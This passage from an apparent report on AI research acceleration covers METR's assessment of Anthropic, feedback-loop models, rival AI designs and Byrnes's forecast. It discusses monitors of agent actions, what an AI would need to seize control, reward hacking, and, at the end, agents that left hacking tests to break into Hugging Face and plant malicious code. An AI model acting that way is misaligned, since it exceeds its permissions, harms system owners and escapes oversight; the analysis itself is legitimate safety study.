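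METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index of test results. METR used it to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

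Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, so it made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. Overall, METR judges that the pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. nostalgebraist's comparison of companies suggests another explanation. If Anthropic got the full benefit of reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI, its earlier pace was unusually slow, and catching up would look like acceleration. METR lists an unusually slow earlier rate among the ways it could be wrong, and thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up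 in late 2025. Progress also sped up in 2024, without AI doing the research. Epoch AI notes that during that acceleration, heavier reinforcement learning, longer thinking and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another.

The published models alone would also fit a single jump with Mythos and no change of pace before or after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this explanation no longer fits once the graph includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

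METR guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and calls that figure substantially uncertain. It also reports that AI working entirely on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that made them think such contributions could come soon.

### Training compute and experiment compute

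METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights the same finding. Anthropic's training runs kept getting bigger, which presumably kept improving the models as before, but the extra progress came from something else.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if the faster progress came from faster research, the researchers must be working two to three times faster than before. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. A model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If each supplied half of the earlier progress, and total progress then doubles while compute's contribution stays the same, the methods have to contribute three times as much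 as before. Cotra uses a range to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that range, or four to nine times. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that labour would have to speed up about ten times today. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

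Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that experiment compute stayed on its old path. A company whose researchers suddenly have far more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them on. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If both inputs double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. Reducing that share by a fifth, for the 20% that METR assigns to other causes, leaves AI with about 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. The size of the correction depends on how much experiment compute Anthropic actually added. A large increase is plausible because its spending on computing is growing rapidly, but that spending also covers training runs and customers' use.

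Purchased training tasks may also have helped. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that pays experts to turn their work, such as arranging the purchase of a company, into practice exercises for reinforcement learning. A developer that buys better exercises can improve its models without a larger training run.

So METR's finding rules out larger training runs as the cause of the speed-up, but not another kind of scaling. To make full use of its automated researchers, Anthropic may have needed many more chips for experiments.

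### Evidence that Anthropic kept back

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing return that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

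Anthropic could gain from appearing to speed up its research. invertedpassion points out that it was about to sell shares to the public, and that a company that improves its products ever more quickly attracts investors. But its earlier statements don't fit that motive well. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

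Cotra explains that Anthropic crosses a threshold in its safety policy if its progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks this has already happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

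### What the companies measured themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

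To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, chat messages and other documents. Claude worked out how staff and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. An independent grader would be more convincing. A share of tasks is also hard to convert into a share of progress, since deciding what the next model should learn may matter more than a hundred routine code fixes. But only very large grading errors could explain such a steep rise over six months.

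Patel reports that the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Spending is an input to research, and in the OpenAI figures that Naam cites, experiments grew far more slowly than token use.

People can't watch all this work directly. In August, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions. IT之家 says an automatic monitor checked these decisions before the agents acted on them. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent. Anthropic's staff can still shut the agents down, but they rely on other software to detect when they should.

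### A simple model of the feedback loop

Even if AI speeds up research, the pace may not keep increasing. Better AI adds to the research effort, but each discovery tends to make the next one harder. An intelligence explosion happens only if the first effect is stronger. Davidson (2026), who studies the economics of AI progress at Forethought, compares the two effects using a single number, r, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

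Let software efficiency be the ability that developers get from a fixed amount of compute, and let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. To double efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research, though, doubling efficiency also doubles the effort going into research each month. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is then

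2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2.4 months | 2.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.6 | 1.59 | 3.2 years | 86 years |

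Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand, and a fairly small change in r determines whether that transformation happens within four years or takes most of a century. If r stayed at 1.5 forever, as in the first row, infinitely many doublings would occur in about two and a half years. Physical limits would prevent that, so r can't stay at 1.5 indefinitely.

The model assumes that AI does all the research, that the number of chips stays the same, and that r doesn't change as discoveries get harder. It also assumes that doubling efficiency doubles useful research effort. The last assumption is the weakest, because copies of an AI lose efficiency when they work together, and they still have to share the chips that run experiments.

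Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the shortage of experiments could matter. With experiment compute fixed, doubling the labour multiplies effort by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds about 1.8. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 1.08 times as long as the last, and progress gradually slows instead of accelerating. The required r would fall if efficiency gains reduced the compute each experiment needs, or if AI researchers got better at choosing which experiments to run.

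### Patel on why AI research suits current models

In November 2026, Patel argued that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected automated research to then produce systems as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel doesn't think today's models are close to general. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he recalls arguing for a year and a half that models are less useful because they learn poorly on the job. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He therefore thinks that general intelligence needs ingredients today's models lack, but that narrow models can find them. He imagines AI researchers making as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

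The argument rests on Patel's view that the goal of mathematics is understanding, whereas AI research only needs a recipe that works. He thinks finding such a recipe takes persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, strengths that models have shown in mathematics.

His main historical example is the transformer. Before 2017, many researchers had identified attention as a way to pass information across long texts and to spread training over more chips. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If one of the field's most valuable inventions was largely a new combination of known parts, models that are good at combining known parts may come up with the next one.

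Cindy Wu, replying to Patel online, objected that most of the work lies in deciding what to measure. A research agent will improve whatever score it is given, and may find a way to raise the score without making the model better. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as prediction error on unseen text, how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a system trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Improvements to AI for one task also tend to help with others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images. Developers first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

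Wu also doubted that AI could supply the data. Patel answered that the public text collections released since 2019 improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering and generating text, which requires little beyond machine learning expertise.

Of Patel's two measures, the video-game test is a better guide to whether someone has found a missing ingredient, because fast learning is one of the abilities that critics say language models lack. Prediction error may barely change when a model gains an important ability. Neither measures strategy against people who are trying to win, which a takeover would need. The transformer example also has a problem, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was far smaller at low compute than at high compute. An AI researcher running low-compute experiments in 2015 might therefore have seen a useful improvement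 without learning how valuable it was.

### Naam on why the loop is too weak

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving faster than nearly any other technology, but thinks this depends on exponentially growing resources. Useful ideas get harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to keep their present pace. He also argues that test scores overstate how well AI does at real research.

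In the simple model above, a loop with a fifth of the strength needed for an explosion would have r = 0.2, and each doubling would take 16 times as long as the last. Naam's calculation is more detailed, but the comparison shows how far his estimate is from what an explosion requires. If he is right, automating research would speed up progress only briefly unless companies keep buying more compute.

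He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. One of his arguments was that there were no signs of acceleration, but less than six weeks later METR reported that Anthropic's progress had about doubled. The report weakens that argument but doesn't refute his others. Anthropic was adding compute and staff, and a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still speed up progress while they kept growing.

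### Davidson's three stages

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson considers it clear from METR's assessment that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought. He is less sure that an intelligence explosion would follow. To see how far the evidence supports one, he splits the feedback loop into three stages and asks what has been learned about each.

Davidson now thinks the link from better AI to more research labour is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate rise in test scores seems to have brought a large rise in useful research labour. METR's 80% estimate matters most at this stage. Someone who thinks AI did less of the work has to explain the faster progress in some other way, usually by concluding that progress has become easier to make.

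**From more labour to more total effort.** Some economists think extra labour is nearly useless without extra compute, just as extra hammers are without extra nails. Suppose researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to finish. Even if AI did the other half instantly, research would only double in speed. Davidson argues that Anthropic has already reached about that speed-up without hitting a limit, which rules out the strongest versions of this view. A limit could still appear later, which he considers the most plausible version.

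His reasoning assumes that labour accelerated and compute did not. Tadepalli's objection could undermine it, because if Anthropic also bought experiment compute at a faster rate, the doubling is weak evidence of what labour could have done alone. Figures for experiment compute before and after October 2025 could probably settle the disagreement.

**From more effort to better AI.** Reinforcement learning made some of the recent progress unusually easy, which suggests that research yields slightly more progress than Davidson had assumed. But this may have been a one-off, because a new method can bring several easy improvements at once and then run out of them, as Ord argued about reinforcement learning.

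Innovations that work better at larger scale complicate this last stage. Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth in algorithmic efficiency by the growth in research inputs. But when a company trains a bigger model with new methods, some of the measured gain in efficiency comes from the extra size. During an explosion driven by software alone, compute would stay roughly constant, so that part of the gain would disappear.

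In an invented example from Davidson, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. The company could instead test the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. The logarithm of the efficiency gain is then about a quarter smaller, which would lower an estimated r of 1.5 to 1.14, or one of 1.2 to 0.91.

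Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. He asks them to publish the numbers. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether the estimated r is well above the threshold or just below it. He is still unsure whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

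### Scale before and after automation

The value of r also determines how long scaling remains necessary. If r is high enough, developers need to scale only until their models can do the research. After that, better software could take AI much further on the chips they already have. If r is too low, automated researchers will still speed up progress, but chips, electricity and money will keep limiting how far AI can get, much as they do in Nesov's forecast. Scale would also remain essential for any idea that shows its value only in an enormous training run, even if an AI came up with it.

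The speed-up at Anthropic is evidence for the first half of the indirect route. Language models made mostly by scaling known methods are helping people improve language models much faster than before. There is still no public evidence for the second half, in which the models find something fundamental that they lack. Either better versions of existing methods or a new way of learning would raise Anthropic's index of test results, and the company redacted most of the information that might show which one caused a rise.

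People also chose the goals. If a human researcher has the decisive idea and thousands of agents test it in a week, the missing ingredient is found sooner, but scaling didn't supply it. The strict version of the indirect route requires the models to come up with the idea themselves, so Ord's doubts about whether AI can ask good questions matter more here than any lack of coding skill.

However, critics who accept that scaled models do useful research can no longer just name something language models lack, such as the ability to keep learning from experience. Claude came to lead a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks despite that weakness, so critics also have to explain why it would stop a large team of models, directed by people, from finding a way to fix it.

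## Rival designs and what their builders say language models lack

Several leading researchers have left large AI companies because they think language models lack something that scaling won't give them. Yann LeCun thinks they lack the ability to predict what an action will do to the physical world. David Silver and Richard Sutton want AI to learn from its own experience instead of from human examples. Builders of neurosymbolic systems want to add explicit concepts and rules. Investors have put billions of dollars into these ideas, but none has yet produced a system that can do as many kinds of work as a language model.

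### LeCun's world models

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, left Meta after 12 years to found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion. In an April lecture, described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called today's systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He thinks they need a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the current state of the world. A system with a world model can compare actions before taking any of them.

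LeCun's evidence is mostly about what AI still can't do. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he grants that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but points out that there are still no domestic robots or cars that can drive themselves anywhere. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He often supports this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, that makes about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the training text of a large language model. However, most of what a child sees each second repeats the second before. Children born blind also grow up as intelligent as others, although they can still touch things and move around.

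LeCun's design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A program that generates video has to predict every pixel, including unpredictable details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA instead turns the video into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe it more abstractly, and predicts those.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that LeCun helped build at Meta. During training, the researchers hid patches of a video, and the network predicted the embeddings of the missing patches. The network could make this task trivial by giving every video the same embedding. To prevent this, the researchers took the correct answers from a second copy of the network that changes only slowly.

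After training on more than a million hours of internet video, the team added a smaller network and trained it on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, so that it learned how each movement changes the scene. To give the robot a task, a person shows it a picture of the desired result. The robot then looks for the series of movements, a, that minimises

‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖

where s is the arm's position, z is the embedding of what the camera sees now, P is the embedding the network predicts after the movements, and z_goal is the embedding of the picture. The robot makes the first movement, looks again and makes a new plan.

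Assran and colleagues tried this in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, running each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

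The robot needed help from the researchers, who moved the camera until they found a position that worked and, for the pick-and-place tasks, supplied pictures of two intermediate stages. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) describes harder tests, including opening a drawer with a cup in the way. The V-JEPA 2 robot model succeeded in only 24 of 120 trials, even after further training on 180 demonstrations. A new version succeeded in 26 at first and 64 after practising on the robot. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a rise on long tasks from 10.9% for earlier JEPAs to 46.2%.

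This is fast progress, but on tasks that a small child finds easy. It also depends on scale. Assran and colleagues improved V-JEPA 2 by using more videos, a larger network, longer training and sharper footage, and the network is a transformer. The head of Odyssey, another world-model company, told the publication Transformer that current world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". These models will need far more data, and first-person video of ordinary chores is so scarce that startups pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook.

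### Whether language models already have world models

A language model might build a world model, because knowing how the world works helps it predict text. Transformer describes two experiments with mixed results. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it the board or the rules. The network learned to represent the board in its internal activity and used that representation to choose moves. In a later study, a transformer learned to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map contained impossible streets. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, adds that a model trained on such directions did badly when it had to take a detour.

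LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a more direct comparison in October 2026. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026), they claim that a small model with the right training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If so, size can't make up for unsuitable data, as Beren also argues about web text. But a model with a better picture of the world may still be no better at planning how to change it.

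The idea is also hard to test because people use the term "world model" so loosely. 蒋 reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the term has come to stand for everything today's AI lacks and that nobody knows what such a model should contain. LeCun defines it more narrowly, as whatever lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). On that definition, a language model that reliably ran robots in unfamiliar homes would be strong evidence against his view.

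Poor physical skills might not stop an AI from taking control if it could get people to do the physical work. A general inability to foresee consequences would be much more serious, since any plan against human opposition depends on predicting how people will react. V-JEPA 2 has not tested that ability, because its tasks involved handling objects such as cups, which don't respond to a plan by opposing it.

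### Learning without human data

Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026. His best-known evidence is AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. DeepMind gave it only the rules. For any position, its neural network estimates how good each possible move is, p, and who will win, v. The program then looks ahead through several hundred positions, concentrating on the promising moves, and this search produces a better set of move probabilities, π. It plays a whole game against itself this way and records the result, z, as a win, draw or loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

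(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

The first term is small when the network predicted the winner correctly. The second is small when the network immediately favours moves it previously found only by looking ahead. A better network improves the next search, which in turn improves the network. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips, and overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after about four hours.

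Silver is now trying to extend this to everything. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first funding round in European history. It has no product yet. Three of its hires worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft II against top professionals. AlphaStar was an achievement, but it also gives a reason to doubt that the approach will extend that far, because DeepMind started its training with recordings of human games. StarCraft was apparently complicated enough that learning from scratch was impractical, and it is far simpler than politics or business.

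Chess has exact rules, a clear winner and games that a computer can play in seconds, but a company can't found 44 million businesses to see which survive. It could simulate them, but Sutton, who taught Silver, doubts that simulations are good enough. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting what it has learned. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Supporters of scaling often quote his *Bitter Lesson*, but the essay favours general methods that learn with more computation, and Sutton objects that language models depend on what people already know.

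If Silver succeeds, the result could be more dangerous than a language model. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the publication Transformer that models trained on human writing pick up roughly normal human values, which developers can then adjust. A system that learns only from rewards doesn't start with those values. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game ignored the finish and drove in circles collecting points. Marblestone thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models first.

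### Adding explicit rules

Before neural networks became dominant, most AI researchers wrote down rules and concepts for a program to manipulate. Neurosymbolic systems combine this approach with neural networks. Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to found Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a very dense net, which still has holes however finely you weave it. He thinks people invent new concepts by continually revising a network of ideas, while a language model can only recombine what its fixed weights already contain.

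His company's early demonstration doesn't prove this. An engineer asked its system for a strong, flexible, light sheet of material, and it proposed layers modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists gave the same task to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a similar answer. Scientists had been publishing papers about such structures for decades.

Case and Danger (2026) provide better evidence in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They built AlexNot, a program with no neural network, to solve ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. AlexNot looks for the shortest program that turns each example into its answer. It solved 13.33% of a public set of puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest,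 it scored 31.53% on the contest's own puzzles, compared with about 24% for the winning system alone.

So explicit search helps a small neural network on a tight budget, but it may help a large one less. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored about 53% on ARC-AGI-2, using far more computing power than the contest allows. Language models can also write and run programs, and the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used Lean to check their proof. In a loose sense, language models are already neurosymbolic. If what they lack is explicit rules, developers can supply those as tools without replacing the model.

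### Claims of impossibility that models have overtaken

In January 2022, LeCun said in an interview that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains anything so obvious. By 2023, ChatGPT could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object.

A more technical argument that he made in 2023 has also done badly. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, then the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

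(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets one token in 10,000 wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 90% chance of being right, but a 100,000-token answer has a chance of about one in 22,000. LeCun concluded that models of this kind were doomed. Reasoning models now write chains of thought that long and solve hard problems with them. This calculation assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but reinforcement learning rewards models for noticing and correcting mistakes. Errors also accumulate in LeCun's own robots. Assran and colleagues list this as a limit on long plans, and the robots cope by looking again after every movement.

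LeCun wrongly predicted that text could never teach models certain tasks, but other objections have held up better. In a recorded talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that we won't reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". Nobody has refuted the claim that scaling alone won't be enough, since reasoning models also needed a new kind of training. The remaining objections are mostly about how models learn.

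### Learning on the job and from few examples

A language model's weights normally stay the same after its developer releases it. It can use whatever is in its prompt and read notes from earlier tasks, but it has to reread those notes each time it needs them. Training it on each day's work risks catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new skill damages old ones. This can happen because a network stores many skills in the same weights. Continual learning means getting better from experience without this damage.

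Sutton says the problem is "totally curable". He and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build an agent with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. They are starting from an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few little-used units in the network. But the tests of it that Sutton's group published in 2024 were about a related problem, in which networks slowly lose the ability to learn anything new. Researchers have made some progress in robotics too. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a world model that adjusts itself while planning, for example when an object is lighter than expected.

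These designs are either small systems or plans for large ones. Developers of language models mostly work around the gap with longer prompts, saved notes and a new model every few months. These workarounds are good enough for Claude to lead a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks, but not for Patel's video editing.

The other gap is sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. Self-driving systems, which aren't language models, show a similar gap. Florida asks learners for 50 hours of supervised practice, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. According to Transformer, Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones. The real miles alone are over 100,000 times the learner's total.

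The learner driver has also spent 16 years seeing and moving, and inherits a brain shaped by evolution. Pretraining gives a language model a similar head start, and GPT-3 and later models have picked up some new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Marblestone suggests that people may have an advantage only in learning what matters in the human world. Copies of an AI system can also share what they learn, so a whole fleet of cars can learn from one car's mistake.

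Both gaps matter more for taking control than for mathematics. An AI system can attempt a proof thousands of times, but there have been few wars between nuclear powers to learn from, and none against an AI. A system that needs many examples would have to rely on what people have written about such conflicts. If taking control took months, the system would also have to remember how its opponents had changed their behaviour. Good notes might be enough for that, but nobody has tested this at that scale.

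### What experts expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In the survey, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. Most of the gains from reasoning models came later. The question also didn't make clear whether new kinds of reinforcement learning count as a current approach, and it didn't cover the indirect route, in which scaled models find the missing ideas.

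The wording of a question can shift researchers' forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116.

Hassabis's forecast only partly supports the sceptics. He gives even odds that one or two big ideas are missing. In the other half of his forecast, as Transformer quotes it, existing techniques reach general intelligence "with some innovation", which is still more than scaling alone.

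Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, goes further and says that the age of scaling has ended. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people do, and he doubted that scaling up another hundredfold would transform them. The larger pretraining runs of 2026 then improved models substantially, so it was premature to say that scaling had stopped bringing gains, but his claim that people learn in a way that models don't still stands. LeCun is the most cautious about timing. He said in April that within five years, at the very best, we might be convinced that we are on a good path to human intelligence.

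In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, from September 2026, Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why 2036 might not be full of superintelligences. Beren Millidge, the blogger on scaling cited earlier, said that models might master everything people can test but still fail to generalise, and that continual learning might remain unsolved, though he thought this unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected each new model to amaze people for about a month before its weaknesses began to hold up the work again. Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten wondered how far today's methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip.

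### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, doesn't believe that language models will ever reach superintelligence, even with reinforcement learning, images and tools. He still expects AI to become able to take over the world, and with less warning than most believers in scaling expect.

In 2025 he argued that language models can't build billion-dollar companies from nothing, as groups of humans do, unless people repeatedly step in to keep the project on track. He concluded that the human cortex must use a learning algorithm that language models lack. He thinks this algorithm is fairly simple, because the cortex consists of about 100 million similar units and the design of the whole body has to fit into some 25,000 genes. Like Yudkowsky, he also points to how little time evolution had to change the brain after our ancestors split from those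 of chimpanzees. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that does what the cortex does.

Byrnes guesses that the algorithm, once somebody finds it, will need very little compute, perhaps a thousandth of what GPT-4's training took. That is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or less than a tenth of what GPT-3's took, and he thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take at most 30 person-years of research, and possibly none.

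The second guess rests on a difference in how the systems learn. A language model gets much of its ability by imitating people, so it becomes useful early and, according to Byrnes, slows down as it runs out of human knowledge to copy. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did, so it would look unimpressive for years. But by the time it could understand the world as well as a person, it would have overcome every obstacle Byrnes can think of, and developers could make it larger and faster and run more copies of it. He estimates that it would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most. This might happen within a single training run, before anyone released a product.

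Such a system would arrive in a world full of unused opportunities, such as poorly secured computers, profitable trades and people open to manipulation. Weaker AI systems would not have had time to exploit them or to help people close them. Byrnes therefore thinks it could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Governments watching the giant data centres would probably miss it, because tens of thousands of groups could afford the hardware. He guesses the algorithm is 5 to 25 years away.

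### What his critics answered

The main reply in the online discussion is that a weaker version would come first. Before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone should be able to train a less efficient system in a huge data centre, probably more than a year earlier. That system would already automate much of AI research. Developers would also combine the new method with language models as soon as it helped, so progress would continue the existing trend. One critic adds that a simple idea can take a long time to perfect. For example, someone could explain the core of a modern language model in thirty pages, but developers took years to build good ones.

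Byrnes answers that imitation would get in the way, because a language model learns to repeat a puzzling statement where a person would ask what it means. He also doubts that the parts can be separated, because a system missing an essential piece of the cortex's algorithm wouldn't be impressive enough for anyone to notice. Another commenter objects that evolution works by small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. A third points out that engineers don't have to follow evolution's order, and that a steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until it has every piece.

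AlphaZero is a weaker precedent than Byrnes suggests. By one critic's estimate, going from a skilled human's level of play to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. That is a small gap, but Go programs had spent years improving through the human range before AlphaZero. It is also doubtful that a single graphics card would be enough. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing each in one byte would take about 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming card, though the brain may not need them all.

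Events since 2025 have also weakened part of the case. Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools like search engines, and saw existing human knowledge as their natural limit. The Navier–Stokes proof went beyond that knowledge, and Anthropic's agents do far more research than a search engine does. If such agents help to find the brain's algorithm, a company with many data centres is more likely to make the discovery than somebody working in a basement.

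Byrnes's central point still holds. The brain shows that a much more efficient way of learning exists, and nobody knows how hard it is to find. His forecast is also difficult to check in time, because the world would look much the same whether he was right or wrong until shortly before the end. Scaling would still matter even if language models turned out to be a dead end, because Byrnes expects the chips that exist by then to be enough to run hundreds of millions of copies of the new system.

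## Two 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems

Byrnes expects a future AI to find a world full of poorly secured computers. Agents running on language models broke into some of them in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Both sets of agents were taking hacking tests and went outside them without anyone telling them to.

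### The attack on Hugging Face

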